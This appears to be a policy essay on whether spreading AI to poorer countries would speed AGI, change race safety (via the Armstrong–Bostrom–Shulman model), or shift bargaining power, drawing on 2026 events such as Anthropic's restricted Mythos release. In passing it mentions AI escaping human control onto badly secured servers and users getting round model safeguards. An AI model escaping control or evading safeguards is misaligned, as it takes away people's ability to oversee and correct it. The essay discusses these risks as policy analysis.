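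In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Those from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented competitors from rich countries. According to UPEN, a British network of universities that works with policymakers, the two economists estimate that global knowledge production could rise by 10% or more if science fully included talented people from low-income countries, though this estimate is optimistic.

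That estimate covers all of science, and AI tools would provide only a small part of what these people lack. A talented 15-year-old in Malawi needs good teachers, a university place and a research job. An AI tutor might help with the teaching, as the trials in Nigeria and Ghana suggest, but she would be about ten years away from joining a laboratory, which is too late to affect AGI if it arrives in the early 2030s.

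Over several decades, the effect can be very large. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world missed while China and India were poor. China now holds about 70% of the world's AI patents and the United States 14%, according to Okolo and Raji. Patents are a crude measure of ideas, but Chinese companies are also the main challengers to the American laboratories. China's rise probably brought AGI closer, but that rise came from 40 years of growth and investment in education, not from a programme to spread a particular technology.

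Many researchers from poorer countries have already moved abroad to work at the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a figure that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. Neither figure is specific to Africa, but African universities face the same competition from richer employers. A policy that persuaded a Nigerian researcher to stay in Lagos instead of joining a laboratory in London would narrow the gap between the countries and, if anything, slow the frontier very slightly, because the London laboratory would lose her expertise.

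She could still contribute from Lagos by publishing, since a laboratory in California can use a good idea from anywhere. But she would find it hard to test her ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Without that kind of compute, she could work on theory or small models, but she couldn't find out whether her method works at the scale of a frontier model.

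### What if AI does the research?

Extra researchers will matter less if AI takes over the research. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. If AI supplied half of all research effort, and people and AI were interchangeable, 10% more human researchers would increase total effort by only 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since the launch of coding agents, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. A one-point rise therefore has about the same effect as hiring 10% more researchers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. In their model, the productivity gain per point would have to reach 15% before AI progress could keep accelerating without more people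 or chips.

The opposite could also happen if AI becomes excellent at writing code and running experiments but remains poor at choosing which experiments to run. Progress would then be limited by the number of people with good judgement, and each of them would contribute more than before. A handful of exceptional researchers from Ghana or Bangladesh could then matter more than the calculations above suggest. This seems less likely to last, because the laboratories are also working hard to automate the choice of experiments.

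### What new users would pay

AI use in poor countries affects frontier AI development most directly through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more compute, which is used to build better models. More customers in the Global South would strengthen that loop only slightly.

The Global South has roughly 4.2 billion working-age people, about four-fifths of the world's total. Raising their rate of AI use from 16.2% to the North's 28.8% would add about 530 million users. How much they would pay is much harder to estimate. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription would take at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. The table assumes a price of $5 a month instead and compares the resulting revenue with the roughly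 $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

| Share of new users who pay $5 a month | Extra revenue a year | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.6 billion | 0.2% |
| 20% | $6.4 billion | 0.9% |
| 100% | $32 billion | 4.4% |

The first row is the most realistic for consumers, since most people use chatbots for free. The second row is also what the companies would earn if 5% of the new users paid the full $20, and it allows for some business customers, who pay more than individuals. The last row is deliberately extreme.

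This extra revenue would speed AI companies up very little. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. If the companies spent all the extra revenue on chips and their stock grew in proportion, they would reach any given amount of compute about two weeks sooner in the extreme case and less than a day sooner in the first row. Even these figures overstate the gain, because some of the revenue would go to Chinese companies with cheaper models, and much of the rest would pay for electricity and chips to serve the new users. In the first row, about 500 million of those users would pay nothing. In the short run, the new users might even slow research down, because the chips serving them wouldn't be available for experiments.

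A better argument is that investors care more about future customers than present ones. If they expected Africa's young and growing population to become a large market in the 2040s, they might put more money into AI now. But they already hope for much larger revenue from companies in rich countries, which pay wages for work that AI might do, so more subscriptions in Africa are unlikely to change many decisions.

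### What poorer countries already supply

Many of the people who prepare data for AI companies live in poorer countries. They label images, compare a model's answers and remove violent or abusive material. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as precarious and points out that a few companies in the Global North capture most of its value. Narrowing the gap would probably make the work more expensive, because workers with better alternatives could refuse low pay. If labelling made up 2% of a laboratory's research budget and wages doubled, the budget would have to rise by 2%, which would barely affect a company whose compute more than triples every year. Laboratories can also use AI to produce and check some of their training data.

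More users would generate more data, much of it in languages that models handle badly. This data would help a model serve Chichewa speakers but would do little to help it design a better algorithm. It might matter more for reaching AGI, which takes more than skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that most of the economy needs, and they suggest that a shortage of data could hold back the broad ones. If so, records of how nurses, farmers and traders in poor countries solve problems might supply some of the missing data. Still, most intellectual work is similar enough across countries that companies could collect nearly all the data they need where people already use AI heavily.

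Poorer countries also supply minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which goes into batteries, and a large share of its tantalum, which goes into small electronic components. Chipmakers need these materials whether or not Congolese miners have access to AI. A richer and better-informed government might negotiate harder or insist on refining the ore at home, which would raise costs a little. Only a prolonged halt in exports would delay AGI noticeably.

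Supplying electricity is a more plausible way for a poorer country to bring AGI forward. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power shortages may limit the growth of compute, and a company that can't get a grid connection in Virginia may look abroad. Kenya has geothermal power, and other countries have large dams. If such sites increased the compute available to the laboratories by 5%, the laboratories would reach any given level of compute about two weeks sooner. But a data centre can serve customers in California while nearby villages have no electricity, so hosting one doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in use, and could widen it where power is scarce.

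Higher demand from poorer countries would also take time to increase the supply of chips. According to *GATE*, a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Until new factories opened, additional buyers would mostly compete with the laboratories for the same chips.

### When sharing slows the frontier

Policies that give poorer countries a share of the inputs to AI could delay AGI. Dennis and colleagues point out that moving chips, researchers or other resources away from the leading developers may slow frontier progress. They add that the slowdown could harm even the countries that receive the resources, if those countries would have benefited from the lost advances.

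The length of the delay depends on how much compute the laboratories give up. If they gave up 10% of their chips and the rest of their stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would reach any given level of compute about a month late. Nobody has tried anything close to this. In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI for development in Africa. By the same arithmetic, taking all of that money from the four companies' 2026 capital budgets would cause a delay of about an hour.

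Some kinds of sharing would have the opposite effect. When a laboratory publishes its training methods, it can still use them, and its rivals can too. Dennis and colleagues also warn that research into getting more computation per dollar from chips, which would make AI cheaper for poor users, could speed up frontier development. Research aimed only at cutting the cost of running finished models would carry less of that risk.

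Whether a delay would be bad depends partly on what AGI would bring. If AGI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, as in the example of two countries above, a month's delay would leave incomes about 0.6% lower from then on, and medical discoveries would come a month late. But a poor country could still gain overall if its share of the chips shortened its lag behind the leaders in adopting AGI by a year. Its income would then be nearly 8% higher, far more than the 0.6% lost to the delay.

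Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge the opposing view, that a delay gives safety work time to catch up. If an extra month of safety work lowered by even one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that wiped out all future income, it would be worth more than the 0.6% it cost. Nobody knows whether a month would achieve that. The laboratories might not spend the month on safety, and if only some of them slowed down, their rivals could use the time to catch up.

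### Weeks compared with decades

Forecasts of AGI differ by far more than any of these effects. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062. By April 2026 it was 2032, according to O'Neill and colleagues. Nobody could detect a change of two weeks, or even several months, against a forecast that moved by 30 years in six years.

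All the delays and savings given here are calculated from estimates of how fast staff and chips have grown, a measure of research returns from a chess program, and a comparison of Olympiad competitors. No study has measured how an actual change in AI use in poor countries affected the frontier. The calculations could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but most would still come to a few months or less. They would be a poor guide if AGI were 30 or 40 years away, because children now at school in Lagos and Dhaka could be running the laboratories by then.

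## Would spreading AI more evenly make the transition safer?

Spreading AI more evenly would probably make the transition slightly safer if it gave poorer countries better defences, but it could make it more dangerous if it enabled more groups to build frontier models. Better defences in poor countries would help protect other countries too, because cyberattacks and epidemics that start in a badly protected country can spread. This is a better reason to include poor countries than the common argument that sharing would calm the race between AI developers. That argument applies only to sharing with rivals that might win the race, which excludes nearly every poor country.

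### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

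In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred, because it also depends on how much a team expects to benefit from a rival's AI. A team that expects to get nothing has high enmity, and a large expected share of the benefits lowers it.

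Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. This matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 if enmity is 1, 0.2 if enmity is 0.5, and 1 if enmity is 0.1. The chance of disaster falls from 90% to 80% to zero as enmity falls.

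Sharing the gains lowers enmity. Suppose losing is worth nothing at first, and then both teams commit to giving the loser a share t of the winner's gains. Losing is now worth t/(1 − t) times as much as winning, so enmity is 1 − t/(1 − t). The last column below multiplies the leader's safety by the share it keeps.

| Share promised to the loser | Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.1 | Leader's expected gain |
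|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 47% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The leader benefits from sharing the proceeds, because about half the proceeds of a safe AI are worth more than all the proceeds of one that will probably fail. But most of the improvement comes only when the split is nearly equal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same racing model to study a milder commitment, in which AI firms promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

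These numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure Δ or e for real companies. Precautions also don't always slow a company down, since customers want AI that behaves reliably. The useful part of the model is its account of who has to receive the gains.

### Sharing with countries that can't win

The leader cuts corners because of what the runner-up might do. If both teams promised 20% of their gains to Kenya and Malawi, the runner-up would still get nothing from losing, and the leader's safety would stay at 0.1. A worldwide fund would raise the leader's safety only through the share that went to the runner-up. If the runner-up were China, which has about 17% of the world's people, a fund that divided 10% of AGI's proceeds equally among everyone alive would give China about 1.7% of the proceeds. The leader's safety would then rise from 0.1 to about 0.102.

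Very few poor countries have enough compute to become the runner-up. Poor countries might join an AI safety agreement in return for benefits, but that wouldn't change the developers' incentives in this model.

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity, but sharing it with a real rival also shrinks the lead. In their model, if sharing halved both the lead and enmity, the leader's safety would stay the same. If it halved only the lead, safety would halve too. Sharing the proceeds is therefore safer than sharing the methods, at least between competitors.

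Later models differ on how much danger it takes to stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the harm doesn't affect either side's choice between moving first and waiting. Fear of coming second then keeps them racing however large the catastrophe might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Findings on secrecy also conflict. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. All of these models include only competitors, so they leave out countries that can't compete.

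### The time before a capability becomes cheap

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute drops like this to two trends. The amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and the amount this task needed halved about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual drop.

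As costs fall, more groups can afford a given capability, but the richest developers can also build something more capable than before. These developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others get it later. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period and want governments to use it to prepare.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to block the spread of a dangerous capability indefinitely would fail. As costs fell, governments would have to police smaller and smaller computers, which would become more intrusive and less effective. She would accept a delay of a year or two, which she calls an adaptation buffer, if people used the time well. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could help power companies and hospitals rework their security, build the best AI into defensive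 software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To prepare for engineered diseases, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor for outbreaks, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as examples.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do. Combining the two seems more sensible than choosing one, since restrictions create the time society needs to adapt.

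The length of the buffer varies a lot. If a capability initially costs $100 million to train, algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and chips keep improving at the rate above, the cost will fall to $1 million in a little over three and a half years. But the buffer can end at once if the developer or a thief releases the model's weights. Open-weight models already trail the frontier by only a few months.

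A country also has to be able to use the buffer. Suppose hackers everywhere get a new tool a year after its invention. A New York bank that repairs its systems after three months is ready for them, while a Nairobi bank that first hears of the problem after twelve has effectively had no buffer.

### When weak defences matter to everyone else

According to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed to cyberattacks because they have less to spend and attackers go where defences are weak. In Kenya, reported cyber fraud cases rose from 153 to 353 in 2024, before the AI models of 2026, and losses nearly quadrupled to 1.5 billion shillings (about $12 million), according to The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats*. Some of the increase may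 be due to better reporting. In a central bank survey, half of Kenya's financial institutions had adopted AI tools, and 52% of respondents cited a shortage of skilled AI staff.

Most of the harm from an attack on a Kenyan bank would fall on Kenyans. But banks around the world use the same software, cloud services and payment networks, so a flaw that attackers exploit in one place may exist in many others. For this reason, Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, wants advanced economies to help developing ones defend themselves. "If there is a big weakness, it will be utilized," she said, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

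Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes malicious code that hit over 200,000 computers worldwide in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. This is a precedent for an attack spreading between countries, but not for one starting in poor countries. Rich countries also have weak defences, and they contain most of the targets whose failure would disrupt the world economy, so protecting poor countries' banks would remove only part of the risk.

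The argument is stronger for disease, because infections can spread between countries that don't use the same software. If cases double every five days, a country that takes 15 days longer to notice an outbreak will have eight times as many cases when it begins to respond, and more infected people will already have travelled. This holds whether the germ is natural or someone made it with AI's help. Laboratories and disease monitoring in poor countries were worth funding before AI, and they are worth more if AI makes engineered outbreaks more likely.

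Better defences would help much less against AI that escapes human control. Toner doubts that adaptation would work against such an AI, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. An escaped AI might run on a badly secured server in Lagos, but most of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States and China, so security in those two countries matters far more.

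### Who got the cyber models of 2026

The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best test so far of how an adaptation buffer works. Anthropic claimed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

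The roughly 50 organisations in the first group were mostly American. Chatham House lists 12 main partners, mostly US technology companies and banks, and over 40 others that Anthropic did not name. US government agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access. OpenAI soon offered a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission and to cybersecurity defenders whose identity it had verified. TechCentral reported that Mythos had forced South African banks onto high alert.

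On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, which relays a Financial Times report, lists 14 of the countries. India is the only one of the 14 that is not high-income, and none is African. The list is incomplete, so it doesn't prove that African organisations had no access. Even in India, only a small number of organisations got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

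Anthropic's way of choosing partners helps to explain this. It looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to prevent the most harm with a limited number of partners. But Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack could shut down every bank in the country and still affect fewer than 100 million people.

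Poorer countries benefited indirectly. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When a company repairs a browser or an operating system, a clinic in Malawi can install the update without using Mythos. But the clinic benefits only if it installs the update. Georgieva points out that patching costs money, and many organisations have old machines or nobody to maintain them. Repairing a browser also doesn't fix software written for one country's tax office or hospitals. The IMF notes that specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but expects protections like this to erode quickly.

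Access could also disappear suddenly. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. It believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the problem was too minor to justify the order. By August, the company was widening access again, but a foreign hospital that relied on either model would have lost it with almost no warning.

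The August expansion could suit poorer countries better. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, and that it was working with security companies to build the model into their products. Customers receive warnings or suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits to secure open-source software, which people in every country can use. But a Kenyan bank still needs an Enterprise plan or a suitable security product, and someone who can check and install the repairs.

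The delay matters because organisations have little time to prepare before other companies have similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first partners therefore had roughly 8 to 14 months to prepare. An organisation that first scanned its code in late August had about 3 to 9 months, and many in poor countries may have none.

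### Does a wide gap cause instability and migration?

Some advocates of sharing AI argue that a wide gap in access between countries would cause unrest and mass migration, which could distract governments or draw rival powers into conflicts just when they need to cooperate. There is little direct evidence for this, because AI has not yet changed incomes in poor countries enough for anyone to measure the political effects.

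Evidence from earlier economic change supports part of the argument. Civil wars are more common in poor countries, and sudden falls in income seem to make them more likely. That is a reason to worry about a country whose garment factories or call centres close within a few years. It is much less clear that people take up arms because another country's incomes are rising faster than their own, so there is less reason to worry about a gap that widens while poor countries also get richer.

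If AI made Niger richer, emigration might increase for some time, because emigration is generally higher from middle-income countries than from the poorest ones, partly because more people there can afford the journey. Economists dispute whether individual countries follow this pattern as they grow. Migration isn't in itself a danger to the transition, and many of the researchers at frontier laboratories are migrants.

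Unrest in a poor country would affect AI safety only if it changed how the leading governments or laboratories behaved. A war that drew in both the United States and China might do that by making them trust each other less. Most unrest would be terrible for the people living through it but would have no such effect, so this argument adds little to the ordinary case for preventing poverty and war.

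### More users and more competitors

Wider access gives more people the chance to do harm. Suppose 1,000 groups can use a dangerous capability, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 10%. If 10,000 such groups can use it, the chance is 63%. The real numbers are unknown, but this is why even a very low rate of misuse worries people who want to restrict access.

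Restricting access by country is a poor way to limit misuse. A criminal in a country without access can often use an account or server elsewhere, while a hospital that follows the rules goes without. Misuse also depends on who the new users are and what system they get. Giving a chatbot to a million farmers adds far fewer capable attackers than giving an unrestricted hacking model to a thousand strangers who already know how to break into computers.

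Extra competitors are a separate danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. If the teams know one another's capabilities, which are spread at random between 0 and 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 83% to 92% when enmity is 1, and from 67% to 83% when enmity is 0.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

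A newcomer far behind the leaders would not make the leader less safe, because the leader's safety depends only on its distance from the runner-up. Extra teams can even help if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Pilz and colleagues raise a more practical objection to having many developers. If a capability turned out to be too dangerous, a few companies might agree to pause, but a pause would be harder to arrange and enforce among dozens.

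### It depends on what is shared

Sharing finished defences, such as patches, security alerts and disease-monitoring systems, carries the least risk because they are of little use to anyone planning an attack. However, attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then target computers that haven't been updated, so it is important to pay for installing patches in poor countries as well as for finding flaws. A programme that did both would give these countries much of the benefit of Mythos without giving anyone new access to the model.

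General access to an AI service carries more risk, but the provider keeps some control. It can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make its safeguards perfect, so some users will get round them. The benefits of access easily outweigh that risk for tasks like writing letters or checking a crop disease, but they might not for help with dangerous biology, because defence may not keep up. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable AI might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker AI.

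Open weights would protect poor countries from a shutdown like the one in June, but they can't be withdrawn if the model proves dangerous. The risk depends on what the model can do, so a small model for translating Swahili and a near-frontier model that can hack into banks need different rules. Delaying the release of the near-frontier model until banks have repaired their systems would preserve the buffer, but only if banks in poor countries also get help with the repairs.

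Sharing chips, training methods and money for development could add competitors, depending on how much is shared. Frontier clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to Toner. With a few hundred, a Kenyan university could build better tools for local clinics, but Kenya would still be far from competing at the frontier. The danger comes from countries that could afford their own frontier cluster, few of which are poor.

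## What say do countries without frontier AI have in the transition?

Countries without frontier AI have little say in how fast developers go or what rules bind them. They can withhold minerals, electricity, land or customers, and they have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. But no poor country seems to have used any of these to change what a frontier laboratory did. AGI would weaken most of this leverage. Poorer countries will therefore probably get better promises before AGI than after it, though they can't be sure that the leading countries would keep them.

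### What these countries could withhold

China has shown that minerals can give a country leverage. It has restricted exports of rare earths and of the technology for processing them. It also banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But China refines these materials as well as mining them. The World Bank points out that mining alone rarely gives a country bargaining power, and most developing countries can't process what they mine. Most Congolese cobalt goes to refineries in China, for example, so an export ban would hurt Chinese refiners long before it affected AI labs in California. The Democratic Republic of Congo suspended cobalt exports for much of 2025, but it did so to raise the price.

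A country that hosts data centres has the most leverage after a company has built them. Before that, the company can go elsewhere, so governments bid against one another. India has offered foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. Once a data centre is built, the host can raise taxes, renegotiate the price of electricity or, in extreme cases, seize the site. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Companies expect it, and the World Bank warns that they may respond by making shorter commitments. The host's leverage also declines as the chips age, because it depends on the company and the company's government for new ones.

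In November 2026, the US government began requiring licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. Malaysia has the fastest-growing data-centre hub in South-East Asia, yet US officials now decide which non-American companies can bring the best chips there.

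Poor countries have little leverage when they threaten to exclude a company, because their customers bring it little revenue. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, for breaking consumer and privacy laws. Meta then said it might leave Nigeria, according to the World Bank. Leaving would probably have hurt Meta much less than it hurt the Nigerians who run their businesses on WhatsApp. A company would find it harder to leave a large group of countries with the same rules, and the World Bank recommends such coalitions.

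Dependence can also shape a government's choices without anyone making a threat. The World Bank gives the example of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that the European Union supported. Countries with close ties to the EU tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States ratified it late or never. A government that relies on the United States for trade and defence may likewise buy American AI without being asked to.

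Finally, a country could refuse to enforce other countries' rules. If the leading powers agreed to ban a dangerous kind of training, a country outside the agreement could host it. This threat is weak today because most of the world's data centres are in the United States and China. But it could grow as training gets cheaper, because a ban would need the help of more governments each year. Poorer countries would do better to offer that help than to threaten to host dangerous training, since powerful countries could respond with sanctions or force.

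### How much of this would survive AGI?

Once machines could do most work, the leading companies would have little need for Kenyan data labellers or Indian engineers. Customers in poor countries would also matter less if their incomes fell further behind.

Minerals, land and electricity might become more valuable for a while, because robots and data centres need a lot of all three. Zambia, for example, could charge more for its copper during a building boom. But AI-led research might find substitutes, and a government far ahead in military technology might coerce a country that refused to sell.

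Votes in the UN General Assembly would probably lose some of their value too. Its resolutions mostly aren't binding, and governments pay attention to them because they want allies and a good reputation. A country that could produce everything it needed would have less use for either.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson examines the extreme version of this worry in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether the leading AI country could end up with more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone, and calls his answer speculative.

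If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their outputs never changes. AGI could change that if it came with machines that do physical work. A country could then spend its output on more robots and AI, which would act as extra workers and produce more output to spend. In Davidson's simplified model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y:

growth rate = kY, which gives Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

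Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is now proportional to its output, so bigger economies grow faster. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 10% a year, the other countries, which together have 40%, start by growing at 6.7% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
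| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output after ten years, which is impossible, so growth would have to level off. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The example also treats the two sides as separate economies. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with one another. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give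 the United States about 70%. A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and a semiconductor industry would be especially hard to build from scratch. Davidson replies that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

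Davidson finds another objection more convincing, that the leader has to invent each technology while followers can copy it by studying its products, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI showed workers in a German factory how to build robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks the government would be most likely to do this if a US-led bloc set out to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the United States.

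A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and there would be nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter argues that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest unless others attacked or embargoed it.

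A bloc that outgrew the rest might also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a single government in control of the whole bloc, could prevent such a split. He adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

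Current policy gives mixed evidence on whether a leader would block copying. The United States is tightening its chip controls, but Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips within about three years, once newer chips have surpassed them, according to HeadTopics. These controls are aimed at a rival, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat Kenya or Ghana. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about 2% of the world's output, so its choice of bloc would hardly affect which one pulled ahead. But the choice could matter enormously to Africans. If Davidson is right, permission to trade with the leader and copy its technology would be worth more to them than almost anything they could win by a vote.

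### Trading benefits for restraint

If the leading countries wanted help enforcing an AI agreement, they could pay for it with a share of AI's benefits. A government has reason to join if

p × B > C

where B is the value of the promised benefits, p is the chance that they arrive, and C is what the restraint costs. Kenya has no frontier programme to give up, so its costs would mostly be for inspecting data centres and controlling exports. If these came to $20 million and Kenya thought there was an even chance of being paid, a promise worth more than $40 million would be enough. As the racing model showed, paying Kenya would not make the leading developers any more careful. It would only buy Kenya's help with enforcement.

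A country with a serious AI programme would ask for much more. China, for example, would be giving up its chance to lead and would have to trust the United States not to exploit its advantage. Money or monitored access to American models might not persuade it. It might demand military technology or a veto over how the United States used its most capable AI, and either would shift the balance of power.

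The hardest problem is that a country far ahead after AGI might be able to break its promises without consequences. Other countries can foresee this, so they might turn down a deal that would have been good for everyone. Small reversible steps, outside inspectors and money held in escrow could build trust before AGI, but they would do little to restrain a country that could ignore sanctions.

Poorer countries should therefore prefer benefits that come early and are hard to take back, such as power stations. Access to a model is riskier because the provider can end it overnight, as the US order of June 2026 showed. But countries with frontier AI need some way to punish a country that cheats. An agreement could offer power stations in return for joining and model access in return for continued compliance.

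### What the nuclear bargain achieved

Governments have made a similar exchange before. In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the UN that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, an idea known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

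Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed other members to help them develop it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

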